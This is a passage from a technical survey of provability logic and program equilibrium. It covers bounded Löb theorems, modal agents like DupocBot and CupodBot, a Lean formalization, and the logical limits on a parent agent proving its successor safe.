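The agent takes the five, although a program that always took the ten would get 10. PA proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0. The implication is true at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, and at the other worlds only because the agent doesn't take the ten there. An agent that searched in PA+1 would ignore world 0 and take the ten. But if we also replace PA with PA+1 in the payoff condition, that agent takes the five as well.

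### Optimal on any fair problem, but not on all of them

Fallenstein's optimality result covers only problems that are *provably extensional*, meaning GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This excludes problems like the one above. If PA is sound, then for every provably extensional problem there is a number n for which modal UDT, searching in PA+n instead of PA, gets the best outcome that any action can bring. The number n may depend on the problem.

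To see why this holds, let f(i) be the outcome that action i leads to. "An agent that always takes action i gets outcome f(i)" is a true sentence without letters, so PA+n proves it if n is large enough. There are finitely many actions, so one n works for all of them. Because the problem is provably extensional, PA+n also proves that if the UDT agent takes action i, it gets f(i). The search therefore stops no later than the best achievable outcome. Wherever it stops, the conditional it has found is true, because PA+n is sound. The agent takes the action in that conditional and so gets the outcome in it, which can't be better than the best achievable one.

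Fallenstein's first version of the theorem added the true facts about actions and outcomes as axioms. Fallenstein and Herreshoff then noticed that a consistency axiom, ¬□ⁿ⊥, was enough.

No single decision theory can be optimal on every fair problem. For any decision theory T, the "evil" problem for T sets its payoffs according to the action T takes in that same problem. The fixed-point theorem makes this self-reference possible. Any agent that takes the same action as T gets the second-best outcome, and any agent that takes a different action gets the best. The problem is fair because an agent's outcome depends only on its action. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a trivial program that always takes some other action gets the best.

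This is consistent with the optimality result, because a stronger version of UDT can succeed where T fails. If there are two actions and T is modal UDT searching in PA, the same rule with PA+2 picks the other action and gets the best outcome. The trivial program also has an unfair advantage, because its author had to know what T would do. Fallenstein proved a version of the result that accounts for this. On a provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as T if its theory proves which action T takes and what outcome T gets.

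### Worlds that predict the agent

Matches in the Prisoner's Dilemma are usually not extensional, because the opponent responds to proofs about the agent as well as to its actual move. For example, FairBot has a contrary counterpart that cooperates if PA proves that the agent *defects*. CooperateBot gets FairBot to cooperate, and DefectBot gets the contrary program to cooperate, but no modal agent can get both programs to cooperate. At world 0 every box is true, so a modal agent makes the same move against both programs there. If it cooperates, PA can't prove that it defects against the contrary program, and if it defects, PA can't prove that it cooperates with FairBot.

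Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how badly modal UDT can do in such cases. An open box contains a thousand dollars, and a predictor puts a million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only the closed one. Fallenstein and Soares wrote a program to calculate modal UDT's choice when the predictor relies on proofs in PA. The program's output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and they then found a mistake in their proof. If the agent considers taking one box before taking both, its search fails and it takes its default action. The closed box is empty whichever default its designer chose, so the agent gets at most a thousand dollars. A program that always took one box would get the million.

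### Several ways to cooperate

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome. Barasz and colleagues list games with more than one such outcome as an open problem, because programs like FairBot can turn such a game into a bargaining problem without resolving it. Suppose programs A and B need to agree on one of two plans, East or West. Either plan is better for both than no agreement, but A prefers East and B prefers West. A looks first for a proof that B will choose East, then for a proof that B will choose West. B looks for the same proofs about A, but starts with West. Each program joins the first plan for which it finds a proof, and withdraws if it finds neither.

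| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | East | West | withdraws |
| B | West | East | withdraws |

Both programs withdraw, although each would have accepted either plan. If B also looked for East first, both would choose East at every world. Löb's theorem can therefore support an agreement without determining which one, and their programmers may prefer different search orders.

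Most earlier work on program games studied their equilibria, whereas *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) examines what happens when players fail to coordinate on an equilibrium. Levine describes a related approach by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which the principals, the people the agents play for, change the agents' available actions and incentives so that no principal is worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play.

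## Proofs of limited length

A program that searches only for proofs of at most k symbols doesn't need FairBot's halting oracle, because there are only finitely many such proofs. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell gave the name DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") to the version of FairBot with this limit.

It isn't obvious that two DupocBots still cooperate, because Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof it yields. A proof that traced the other program's search would certainly be too long, since it would have to go through every possible proof of up to k symbols.

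### Löb's theorem with lengths

Critch solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) with a version of Löb's theorem for a whole family of sentences. Let S be a theory that includes PA, let p[k] be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose S proves that for every k,

□_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k].

If f grows fast enough, there is a number k̂ such that S proves p[k] for all k above k̂.

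How fast f must grow depends on how much longer it takes to verify a proof inside S than to write it down. If φ has a proof of ℓ symbols, then □_ℓ φ has a proof too, and the proof expansion function e(ℓ) bounds the length of that second proof. The theorem requires f(k) eventually to exceed e(c log k) for every constant c. The logarithm appears because the number of digits in k grows as log k. If the only notation for k in S were a zero followed by k strokes, every sentence that mentioned k would be longer than k symbols, and DupocBot could never find a proof of such a sentence.

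The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem and keeps track of proof lengths. Take f(k) = k, DupocBot's budget, and suppose e grows no faster than a polynomial. Let g(k) = (log k)², a much smaller budget than k. The diagonal lemma gives a formula L[k] such that S proves L[k] ↔ (□_g L[k] → p[k]). Now reason in S about any large k, writing L and p for L[k] and p[k].

1. Suppose L has a proof of at most g symbols. Then □_g L has a proof of at most e(g) symbols.
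2. A proof of L → (□_g L → p) takes some multiple of log k symbols. Joining it to the two proofs from line 1 gives a proof of p.
3. That proof has about g + e(g) + c log k symbols, which is less than k when k is large. So □_k p holds, and p follows by the hypothesis of the theorem.
4. Lines 1 to 3 establish □_g L → p, which is equivalent to L. So L holds for every large k.
5. The proof of line 4 treats k as a variable, so it has a fixed length, and filling in a particular k adds only a multiple of log k symbols. L therefore has a proof of at most g symbols.
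6. By lines 1 to 3, p.

This argument is also a single proof with k as a variable, so each p[k] has a proof whose length is a constant multiple of log k. That length is less than k when k is large enough.

Let p[k] be "DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy". S can prove from the code that if p[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, the search will find it and the program will cooperate. This is the hypothesis □_k p[k] → p[k]. So for every k above some threshold, p[k] has a proof that fits the budget, and both copies find it and cooperate. The proof can be short because it uses only what the program does if its search succeeds, and does not trace the search step by step. DupocBot is also unexploitable at every budget if S is sound, for the same reason as FairBot.

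Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that k̂ might be a non-standard number, one of the infinitely large elements in some structures satisfying PA's axioms. In that case, no program that runs for a finite time could reach cooperation. But we choose k̂ outside S by comparing the lengths of particular finite proofs, rather than inferring its existence from a theorem of S, so it is an ordinary number.

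### What needed repair

Lines 3 and 5 compare growth rates inside S, so S must prove that k exceeds g + e(g) + c log k from some point on. It isn't enough for this to be true.

Levine reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems, and that Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July. Levine's survey doesn't describe the gap but says the theorem requires "internal domination". This fits the point about lines 3 and 5, where f must outgrow the other lengths and S must prove that it does.

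Without that requirement the theorem is false. Let p[k] say that no number up to k codes an S-proof of a contradiction, and let f(k) be k if p[k] is true and 0 otherwise. S is consistent, so f(k) is in fact always k. S proves □_{f(k)} p[k] → p[k] for every k, because either p[k] is true or f(k) is 0, and nothing has a proof of 0 symbols. The theorem would then give an S-proof that p[k] holds for every k above k̂, so S would prove its own consistency, which it can't do.

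DupocBot's budget is k, and S can prove that k outgrows every power of log k. The repaired argument therefore still gives cooperation if e is small enough for the actual proof system and S can prove that it is.

### A concrete proof system in Lean

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, supplied both facts for a particular S. Their theory is PA with two extra constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. The axiom does not specify which is which. The length of a proof is its number of symbols.

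Critch had assumed that e is linear. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies e only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k. They also proved that S itself can prove this bound. The whole formalization has about 159,000 lines of Lean 4, of which this step took about 96,000. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months, from definitions and statements that the researchers designed. Lean checks every proof, so a reader mainly has to trust ten definitions and the library by Saitou and Noguchi that the work builds on.

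The same group's earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs. The researchers proved the 45 outcomes by hand, and an automated pipeline then reproved 40 of them. According to Levine, the paper's bounded Löb theorem applied to a proof calculus made for the purpose. The November version covers twelve programs and decides 69 of the 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. A separate Lean library by A. M. Berns, *ModalAgents*, formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, but without a limit on proof length.

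The new proofs also corrected an example. Critch, Dennis and Russell had described a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. They expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but it defects against every opponent once k is large. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" would also be provable, since its first half would be false. DIMCID would find that proof and defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem it does defect.

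These results hold for all sufficiently large k, but they don't establish how large k must be. Running the programs doesn't settle this either, because a complete search through proofs of length k is impractical. Levine poses the general question as an open problem. If □P → P has a proof with k symbols, how long can the shortest proof of P be, as a function of k and the length of P? In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the step from L to □L adds the most length, because it requires verifying the proof of L inside the theory. The degree-16 bound should therefore give a polynomial answer for Duclaux and colleagues' S. Levine also wants explicit constants, so that a programmer could calculate a sufficient budget.

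The first case to work out would be the threshold k̂ for two DupocBots in a specific system. Levine suggests starting with two given programs and a weaker theory, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. The next question would be whether, over a family of such pairs, the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

### Swapping cooperation and defection

CupodBot is DupocBot with the two actions exchanged. It cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell listed the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot among their open problems.

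Without a budget, the chain of worlds determines what each bot does. Let d be "DupocBot cooperates" and c be "CupodBot cooperates". Then d ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬d. At world 0, d is true and c is false, and at every higher world d is false and c is true. So CupodBot cooperates, and DupocBot defects because it would need a proof that CupodBot's search fails, and PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. With a budget, this reason no longer applies, because for any particular k, S can prove that a failed search fails by checking all the candidates. The remaining question is whether any proof of this fits within k symbols.

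Duclaux and colleagues found a way to settle the match without estimating any lengths. If we exchange the two action constants throughout any proof in S, the result is still a proof, because PA's axioms don't contain these constants and the extra axiom is symmetric in them. The new proof has the same number of symbols, so a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if its swapped version does.

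DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Each program is the other with the actions swapped, so swapping the actions in this statement also swaps the programs. The result is "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is the statement CupodBot tries to prove. Hence either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though S had proved that it cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound. Both searches therefore fail at every budget, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default.

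This proof depends on two design choices. A sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by its code number, which would stay the same if the action constants were exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to each program by an expression that contains these constants, so that swapping them turns the name of one program into the name of the other. They also include the action axiom in both orders, so that the swap adds no symbols. In a theory that fixed cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, the two searches might need proofs of slightly different lengths, and the argument would not work as it stands.

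### Proving that a search failed

The nine undecided pairs all involve a program that has to prove, within its own budget, that another search fails. Such a proof can be longer than the budget of the search it is about. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches up to k symbols for a proof that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. If such a proof existed, AntiBot would cooperate and S would have proved a falsehood. So no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. S can prove that AntiBot defects, but only with more than k symbols.

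CupodTrollBot, from one of the undecided pairs, cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent's text is CupodBot's. When it plays DupocBot, it finds no such proof, because DupocBot's text is different, so it cooperates. DupocBot also cooperates if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Otherwise DupocBot defects, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

To find that proof, DupocBot must show that a search of budget k fails. Con(n) is the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If S could prove a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could prove anything within k symbols, including that DupocBot's text is CupodBot's. A proof that the search fails can therefore be extended by a few lines into a proof of Con(n) for an n slightly below k. So DupocBot cooperates only if S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

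S does prove Con(n) for each particular n, since it can check every candidate proof. Proofs that check every candidate are exponentially long, but much shorter ones exist. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and PA can define truth for formulas of limited size, though not for all formulas at once. Pavel Pudlák used this fact to find proofs of Con(n) whose length is polynomial in n. Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pudlák (in 1986) showed that, for some ε > 0, every proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols.

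AntiBot helps explain this lower limit. If "AntiBot defects" had a proof of k symbols, S could verify that proof in e(k) symbols and derive a contradiction in roughly k + e(k) symbols. Proving Con(n) for an n of that size would therefore prove that AntiBot defects, and any proof of that takes more than k symbols. If e has degree 16, a proof of Con(n) needs at least about n^(1/16) symbols.

This leaves a wide gap, and the outcomes of the undecided matches depend on whether about n symbols are enough. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues knew of no answer. For each undecided match, they proved what happens if the required proof fits the budget and if it doesn't.

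PrudentBot needs PA+1 because its second test requires a proof that FairBot's search fails, which is an unbounded form of this problem. Duclaux and colleagues study a bounded PrudentBot that runs both tests in S with the same budget k. If the proofs it needs fit within k, it cooperates with DupocBot and with itself for large k. Otherwise, both matches end in mutual defection, as happened to the weakened PrudentBot that used only PA.

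A designer could avoid this problem by having the program run its second test in S plus the axiom that S is consistent. The proof that FairBot's search fails would then need only a multiple of log k symbols, because the axiom rules out contradictions of every length. A larger budget can also help. For example, DupocBot would cooperate with CupodTrollBot if DupocBot's budget were large enough for the proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

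### A parent with a budget

The Löbian obstacle arose for a parent and successor that both reason in T, with no limit on the length of the successor's proofs. If the successor instead considers only proofs of at most k symbols, T can prove □_k φ(b) → φ(b) for every action b, because there are only finitely many such proofs. The parent can then approve a successor that reasons in the same theory, as long as the parent's own limit on proof length is large enough.

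Pudlák's method avoids listing the successor's possible proofs one by one, which would conflict with the Vingean principle. The parent can define truth for formulas of at most k symbols and prove by general reasoning that every proof of at most k symbols has a true conclusion. The length of the parent's proof is polynomial in k.

The parent can't make its safety proof very short, though. Suppose the successor will drain the canal if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that draining leads to G or ∅. Suppose also that draining leads to neither, and that T has a short proof of this. Then the statement "if the successor drains the canal, the outcome is G or ∅" is true exactly when the successor doesn't drain the canal, which is exactly when the statement has no proof of at most k symbols. This is AntiBot's sentence in another form. The successor therefore never drains the canal, but proving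 the statement takes more than k symbols. The parent's general safety proof implies the statement, so it must also have at least about k symbols. The parent can avoid this only if it can show that the successor will settle on another action before it considers draining.

A parent that reasons in T therefore can't use this kind of proof to approve a successor that searches for much longer proofs than the parent can, which is one way a successor was supposed to be more capable. If the safety proof needs many more than k symbols, budgets also shrink with each generation. For example, if it needed k² symbols, a parent with a budget of 2⁶⁴ symbols could approve a successor with a budget of 2³², and after six handovers the budget would be 2. If slightly more than k symbols were enough, budgets would hardly shrink. Answering the question about Con(n) would help show which case is closer to the truth,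 because the safety proof in the canal example also yields a proof of Con(n) for n slightly below k.

A parent that reasons in T^+1 has reflection for T as an axiom, so its safety proof needs only a multiple of log k symbols. It can approve a successor with a far larger budget than its own, but that successor has to reason in T.

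## What a propositional formula cannot say about a successor

GL determines the outcome of any match between modal agents, so we might hope it can also determine whether the parent should hand over the lock. To find out, we have to write the parent's problem using only propositional letters, connectives and a single box.

Suppose the successor has m possible actions. Let bᵢ be "the successor takes action i" and let g be "the outcome is G or ∅". What the parent learns from the successor's code is then

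C: (b₁ → □(b₁ → g)) ∧ … ∧ (bₘ → □(bₘ → g)),

and what it would like to prove is

D: (b₁ → g) ∧ … ∧ (bₘ → g).

T proves C, so it also proves □C, but GL does not prove C ∧ □C → D. As with a single action, this is because C and □C hold at world 0 even if the successor takes action 1 and g is false.

This translation loses information because letters have no internal structure. GL allows b₁ and b₂ to both be true, although the successor can take only one action at a time. We can add ¬(b₁ ∧ b₂) as a premise, and do the same for any other facts about the lock, as long as we need only finitely many.

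### Lists in place of quantifiers

The parent's original claim covered every action the successor might take. If the lock is to run for ever, it also has to cover every moment and every later generation. GL has no "for every", and a long conjunction is a poor substitute. Let A(t) be "the water is below the red mark at moment t". For any fixed n, GL proves

□A(0) ∧ … ∧ □A(n) → □(A(0) ∧ … ∧ A(n)),

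with a separate letter for each moment, because we can write the n+1 proofs one after another. The corresponding statement for all moments is ∀t □A(t) → □∀t A(t), which logicians call the Barcan formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is false when A(t) is "t does not code a proof of ⊥", the same example that Weaver used against reflectively coherent belief. A designer who checked the finite version and assumed that it carried over would therefore accept an invalid inference.

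We could instead use one letter, s, for the whole sentence "the water never passes the red mark". The formula is then about the right sentence, but it is no longer connected to proofs about particular moments.

An infinite list of formulas doesn't replace the quantifier either. Write ◇φ for ¬□¬φ, which means that T does not refute φ, and consider an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia:

◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), □(p₂ → ◇p₃), …

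We might read pₙ as "the axioms of generation n are true". Any finite part of the list holds at some world in a model of GL, but the whole list never does, because each ◇ requires a step to a lower world and no path descends forever. GL still cannot derive a contradiction from the list, since a derivation uses only finitely many premises.

*Infinitary provability logic* (Mojtahedi, Pakhomov and Soldà, 2026) studies a version of GL with infinitely long conjunctions. Its axioms for infinitary modal logic include the counterpart of the Barcan formula, so if every formula in an infinite set is provable, the conjunction of the set is provable too. This fails for PA, where proofs are finite. The paper interprets the box as provability in certain set theories whose proofs may be infinite, and no machine could check an infinite proof line by line.

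GL also cannot express the criterion "provable at some number of levels", which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried and rejected. For a fixed n, GL can express □φ ∨ □□φ ∨ … ∨ □ⁿφ, but this reduces to □ⁿφ because □φ implies □□φ. No formula covers every n at once, even when φ is ⊥. Suppose PA proved that some letterless sentence F of GL is equivalent to "□ⁿ⊥ holds for some n". Then PA would prove □ⁿ⊥ → F for every n. Since □ⁿ⊥ is true at all the worlds below n, F would be true at every world of the chain, so PA would prove F. But if PA is sound, F is false and PA cannot prove it.

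The negation of that sentence states that every theory in the consistency tower is consistent. Barasz and colleagues use an equivalent statement, the consistency of PA+ω, to give an example of a move that can't be predicted in any theory PA+n. They also list quantifiers over agents as an open problem, with the example of an agent that cooperates with Y if some theory proves that Y will cooperate with it and that Y is unexploitable, given the consistency of another theory. This agent isn't modal, because saying that Y is unexploitable is a claim about every possible opponent.

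### What a single box leaves out

A parent that reasons in T^+1 can trust a successor that reasons in T, because it can prove □φ → φ when the box refers to T. If we use the same box for the parent's own proofs, we write that the parent has proved this as □(□φ → φ), and Löb's axiom then gives □φ. This translation therefore represents a parent that trusts its successor about φ as having already proved φ.

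PrudentBot uses two theories but still has a formula in GL, because PA+1 adds only one axiom to PA, and that axiom, ¬□⊥, is a sentence of GL. The formula □(¬□⊥ → φ) therefore expresses provability of φ in PA+1. This method does not work for T^+1. Suppose one sentence θ implied every instance of reflection for T, including □¬θ → ¬θ. T would then prove □¬θ → ¬θ without assuming θ, because if θ is false, ¬θ already holds. By Löb's theorem, T would prove ¬θ, so any single sentence strong enough to replace the reflection principle contradicts T.

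The box also ignores the length of proofs. Suppose the successor takes an action b only after finding a proof of b → g with at most k symbols. In GL this becomes b → □(b → g), which is true but omits the length limit. Without that limit, T can't prove that the successor's conclusions are true. A parent relying on the GL formula would therefore reject a successor that it could have approved from the full description.

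Modal agents respond only to behaviour, and a parent whose propositional letters all describe valves and water has the same limitation. Suppose two successors would move the valves in the same way, but only one keeps an emergency shut-off routine that nothing in this lock triggers. Both satisfy the same formulas, even though the parent may want to keep the routine in case someone installs the program in another canal. We could add a letter for "the routine is in the code", but no law of GL would connect it with what the program does elsewhere.

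Probabilities cause a similar problem. If one successor lifts the boat safely with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.5, T doesn't prove b → g for either. We could use one letter for "the probability is at least 0.999" and another for "the probability is at least 0.5", but we would have to add a separate assumption that the first implies the second. A formula also can't express that sinking a boat is a thousand times worse than delaying it. Modal UDT ranks outcomes only by the order in which it searches for proofs, which doesn't record how much better one outcome is than the next. Barasz and colleagues list reasoning with probabilities as another open problem, and they expect it to introduce the difficulties of bargaining, because players could then randomise.

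### If the parent handed over the lock

The parent's claim has the form "if I hand over, the outcome will be acceptable". GL's arrow is material implication, which is true whenever its first half is false. So if T proves that the parent won't hand over, it also proves both "if I hand over, the boat will get to the top" and "if I hand over, the canal will drain".

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows how this can mislead a decision procedure. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The paper applies proof-based UDT to a program that always chooses Low, to find which action would be best for it. PA proves that the program doesn't choose Med, so it also proves that choosing Med would yield 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it finds this proof and recommends Med.

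The lock program, like the program in this example, is deterministic, so its code and input allow only one action. It is logically impossible for it to take any other, and Soares and Fallenstein call the supposition that it does a counterpossible. Some counterpossibles seem more reasonable than others, but formal derivation can't distinguish the reasonable ones because everything follows from a contradiction.

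Barasz and colleagues nevertheless describe provability as "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning", for questions such as what the opponent would do if one's own move were different. PrudentBot's test against DefectBot supports their claim to some extent. It shows how the opponent responds to defection without supposing anything impossible, since DefectBot really does defect. The parent could likewise prove how the successor behaves in a second lock with higher water, or what happens to a different parent that always hands over. The answers will be useful if changing the program or lock alters only the feature the parent is interested in.

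The method doesn't help when the supposition concerns the agent's own choice. In Fallenstein's problem with the two bills, modal UDT takes the ten only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent. The designer wanted to know what would happen if the agent took the ten in an ordinary situation, but no world in the chain represents this.

The worlds of a GL model are levels of provability, and GL's laws make little sense if the worlds are read as possible deployments, with □φ meaning that φ holds in all of them. Under that reading, a successor that is safe in every possible deployment should be safe in the actual one, so □φ → φ should be a law. Adding this law to GL would lead to a contradiction through the necessitation rule, which is why the logic S, which includes the law, drops that rule.

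Some proof-based agents guard against misleading conditionals with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. A sound theory therefore never proves that the agent will avoid an action. Benson-Tilsen shows in *UDT with Known Search Order* that, for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only this rule guarantees optimal behaviour.

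The rule would be alarming in a program that controls a canal lock, since the program would open both pairs of gates if it found a proof that it never does so. If the theory is sound, the program never finds such a proof, but at world 0 everything is provable, so the program opens the gates there. The rule therefore ensures that each action occurs at some world. If the gates open only at world 0, the parent still can't learn from the conditional what opening them would do to the canal.

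*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes instead that the value an agent expects from an action counterfactually should equal the value it expects conditional on taking the action. If the two differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. This standard requires probabilities, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is unclear how to condition on an action with probability zero.

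### "Never" and "eventually"

In GL, the statement that a consistent theory's proof of s can be trusted is

¬□⊥ → (□s → s).

This isn't a theorem. The table shows a model with two worlds in which it fails at world 1.

| | World 0 | World 1 |
|---|---|---|
| s | true | false |
| □s | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true |
| □s → s | true | false |
| ¬s → □¬s | true | false |

The valve that closes if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 is an actual case, because "the valve will close" is equivalent to □⊥.

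Now let s be "the water never passes the red mark", where the level at each moment can be calculated. T proves ¬s → □¬s, because if s were false, a calculation for a single moment would refute it. With this as a premise, we can derive the formula.

1. Suppose that ¬□⊥ and □s are true but s is false.
2. Since s is false, the premise gives □¬s.
3. By distribution, □s and □¬s together give □⊥.
4. This contradicts ¬□⊥, so s is true.

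GL therefore proves

(¬s → □¬s) → (¬□⊥ → (□s → s)).

The last row of the table shows that the new premise is false at world 1, so it excludes the countermodel.

Someone has to supply this premise, because a letter that stands for "the water never passes the mark" looks the same as one that stands for "the valve will close". *The Σ1 Provability Logic of HA* (2014) describes Albert Visser's systematic way to do this, which adds p → □p to GL for every letter p, but not for compound formulas. The resulting logic proves a formula exactly when PA proves every translation of it in which each letter stands for a sentence of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". In the flood example, p is "the water passes the mark at some moment" and s is ¬p.

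The axiom must be restricted to letters. Replacing p with ¬p would give ¬p → □¬p, which means that if the water never passes the mark, PA proves that it never does. This is false when p is □⊥. Visser's logic, unlike GL, therefore does not allow substituting an arbitrary formula for a letter.

Even with the premise, GL doesn't single out "never" statements. *Self Provers and Σ1 Sentences* (2020) calls a sentence that implies its own provability a self prover, and notes that φ ∧ □φ is one for every φ. It also reports that Guaspari showed many self provers are not equivalent to any statement that some number passes a mechanical check. So if φ is "every boat eventually reaches the top", the derivation also applies when s is the negation of φ ∧ □φ, and that negation isn't obviously a claim that something never happens.

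The parent also can't drop the assumption that the successor's theory is consistent. Every formula of the form □A is true at world 0, so if s is false there, □s → s fails even though ¬s → □¬s holds. For some "never" statements, trusting the successor's proofs amounts to believing that its theory is consistent. Let s be "the waiting valve never closes", which is equivalent to ¬□⊥. As shown earlier, □¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥, so □s → s is equivalent to □⊥ → ¬□⊥, which simplifies to ¬□⊥.

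To trust its successor about every "never" statement, a parent needs exactly one axiom beyond T, the consistency of T, which it can't prove in T.

### Why another axiom would not help

Solovay's theorem rules out a missing axiom as the reason GL fails to prove a useful inference. As Mojtahedi and colleagues put it, the consequences of Löb's theorem exhaust what PA can prove about its own provability in this language.

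*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) gives a stronger version, in which a single assignment of sentences to letters works for every formula. Under this assignment, PA proves the translation of a formula only if GL proves the formula. Anyone can therefore test a new axiom on the same sentences, and if GL doesn't prove the axiom, PA won't prove its translation.

The further *true* principles in the logic S don't help a parent that reasons in PA, because PA can't prove them in general.

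Visser's axiom doesn't conflict with Solovay's theorem, because it applies only when letters stand for a restricted class of sentences. If we adopted ¬□⊥ → (□p → p) as a law for all sentences, we would be treating the waiting valve like the flood. We need a new kind of letter to separate the two cases. Similarly, we need a second box to distinguish the parent's theory from the successor's, and a symbol for proof length to record a budget. The parent's difficulty with "for every action" also comes from the vocabulary, although a logic with quantifiers would still be subject to Löb's theorem.

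### What the restriction buys

GL leaves these things out, but every question it can express has a definite answer. Each formula has either a derivation or a finite countermodel, and the countermodel often shows what is missing. In the table above, trust fails at world 1 even though T is consistent there, so assuming consistency isn't enough.

The fixed-point theorem also determines how a successor behaves when its rule refers to its own actions. Suppose the successor takes action 1 if it finds a proof that this is safe. Otherwise it takes action 2 if it finds a proof that action 2 is safe:

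b₁ ↔ □(b₁ → g)

b₂ ↔ ¬b₁ ∧ □(b₂ → g).

The solution of the first equation is □g, as before, and the solution of the second is ¬□g ∧ □(g ∨ □g). To check the second, let X stand for g ∨ □g. Substituting the solution for b₂ turns b₂ → g into □X → X, and by Löb's axiom □(□X → X) is equivalent to □X, as required.

Suppose T proves that action 2 is safe but doesn't prove that action 1 is. The successor then takes action 2, and if T is sound, the outcome is G or ∅. The parent can prove that if the first search fails, the successor will take action 2 and g will be true. It can also prove that the first search succeeds only if T proves g. So it can prove g ∨ □g. It can't prove g itself, because then T would also prove b₁ → g, and we assumed that T doesn't prove action 1 is safe.

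The parent therefore can't approve a successor whose only actual action is one that T proves safe. The obstacle is action 1, which the successor takes only at worlds where T proves g. If g were the claim that the water never passes the mark, a parent that had T's consistency as an extra axiom could complete the proof. If g were the claim that the boat eventually reaches the top, the parent might need reflection.

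Since fixed points are unique, this analysis doesn't depend on the successor's programming language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the most straightforward version of GL with quantifiers lacks the fixed-point property, so a designer who needs to say "for every action" can't count on solving a successor's equations this way.

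## Logics with several provers, quantifiers, named proofs or weaker axioms

To tell the parent's theory from the successor's, we can add a second box to GL. Let □φ mean that the successor's theory T proves φ, and let △φ mean that the parent's theory U proves φ. "The stronger parent trusts the weaker successor about φ" then becomes

△(□φ → φ).

Löb's axiom, which reduced the single-box version to □φ, doesn't apply here because the inner and outer boxes refer to different theories.

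### One box for each theory

Carlson and Smoryński developed logics for pairs of theories in the 1980s. Becker (2025) compares four of them in *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics*. Each contains the axioms and rules of GL for both boxes.

| Logic | Further axioms | When they hold |
|---|---|---|
| CS | □φ → △□φ and △φ → □△φ | for any two suitable theories |
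| CSM | those of CS, and □φ → △φ | U proves everything T proves |
| CSMP | those of CSM, and △φ → □(△⊥ ∨ φ) | U adds to T only axioms of the form "this never happens" |
| ER | those of CS, and △(□φ → φ) | U proves reflection for T |

The axioms of CS hold because checking a proof is a calculation that either theory can carry out, whichever theory the proof belongs to.

The extra axiom of CSMP holds for PA and PA+1. If PA+1 proves φ, then PA proves that φ follows from the consistency of PA. If PA is inconsistent, so is PA+1. So PA proves that either φ is true or PA+1 is inconsistent. The axiom does not hold in general for PA and PA^+1 (the logic of that pair is ER), so it distinguishes the consistency tower from the reflection tower.

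In ER, the parent can complete the proof that failed in GL. As before, let q be "the successor takes the action" and p be "the outcome is G or ∅".

1. △(q → □(q → p)), from the successor's code.
2. △(□(q → p) → (q → p)), by the ER axiom.
3. △(q → p), from lines 1 and 2.

The parent doesn't always need a theory stronger than PA for this. PA already proves reflection for IΣₙ, a fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas with a limited number of alternating quantifiers, so a parent in PA can trust a successor that uses only this limited induction. According to Becker, ER is the exact logic of the pair IΣₙ and PA, and also of the pair PA and the set theory ZF.

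Löb's axiom still holds for each box separately, and it rules out mutual trust. Suppose T and U each prove that the other is consistent. T can prove that U proves T's consistency. T can also prove that if T were inconsistent, U would prove that too, which would make U inconsistent. Since T proves that U is consistent, T proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. So if a parent and its successor both have consistent theories, at most one of those theories can prove the other consistent.

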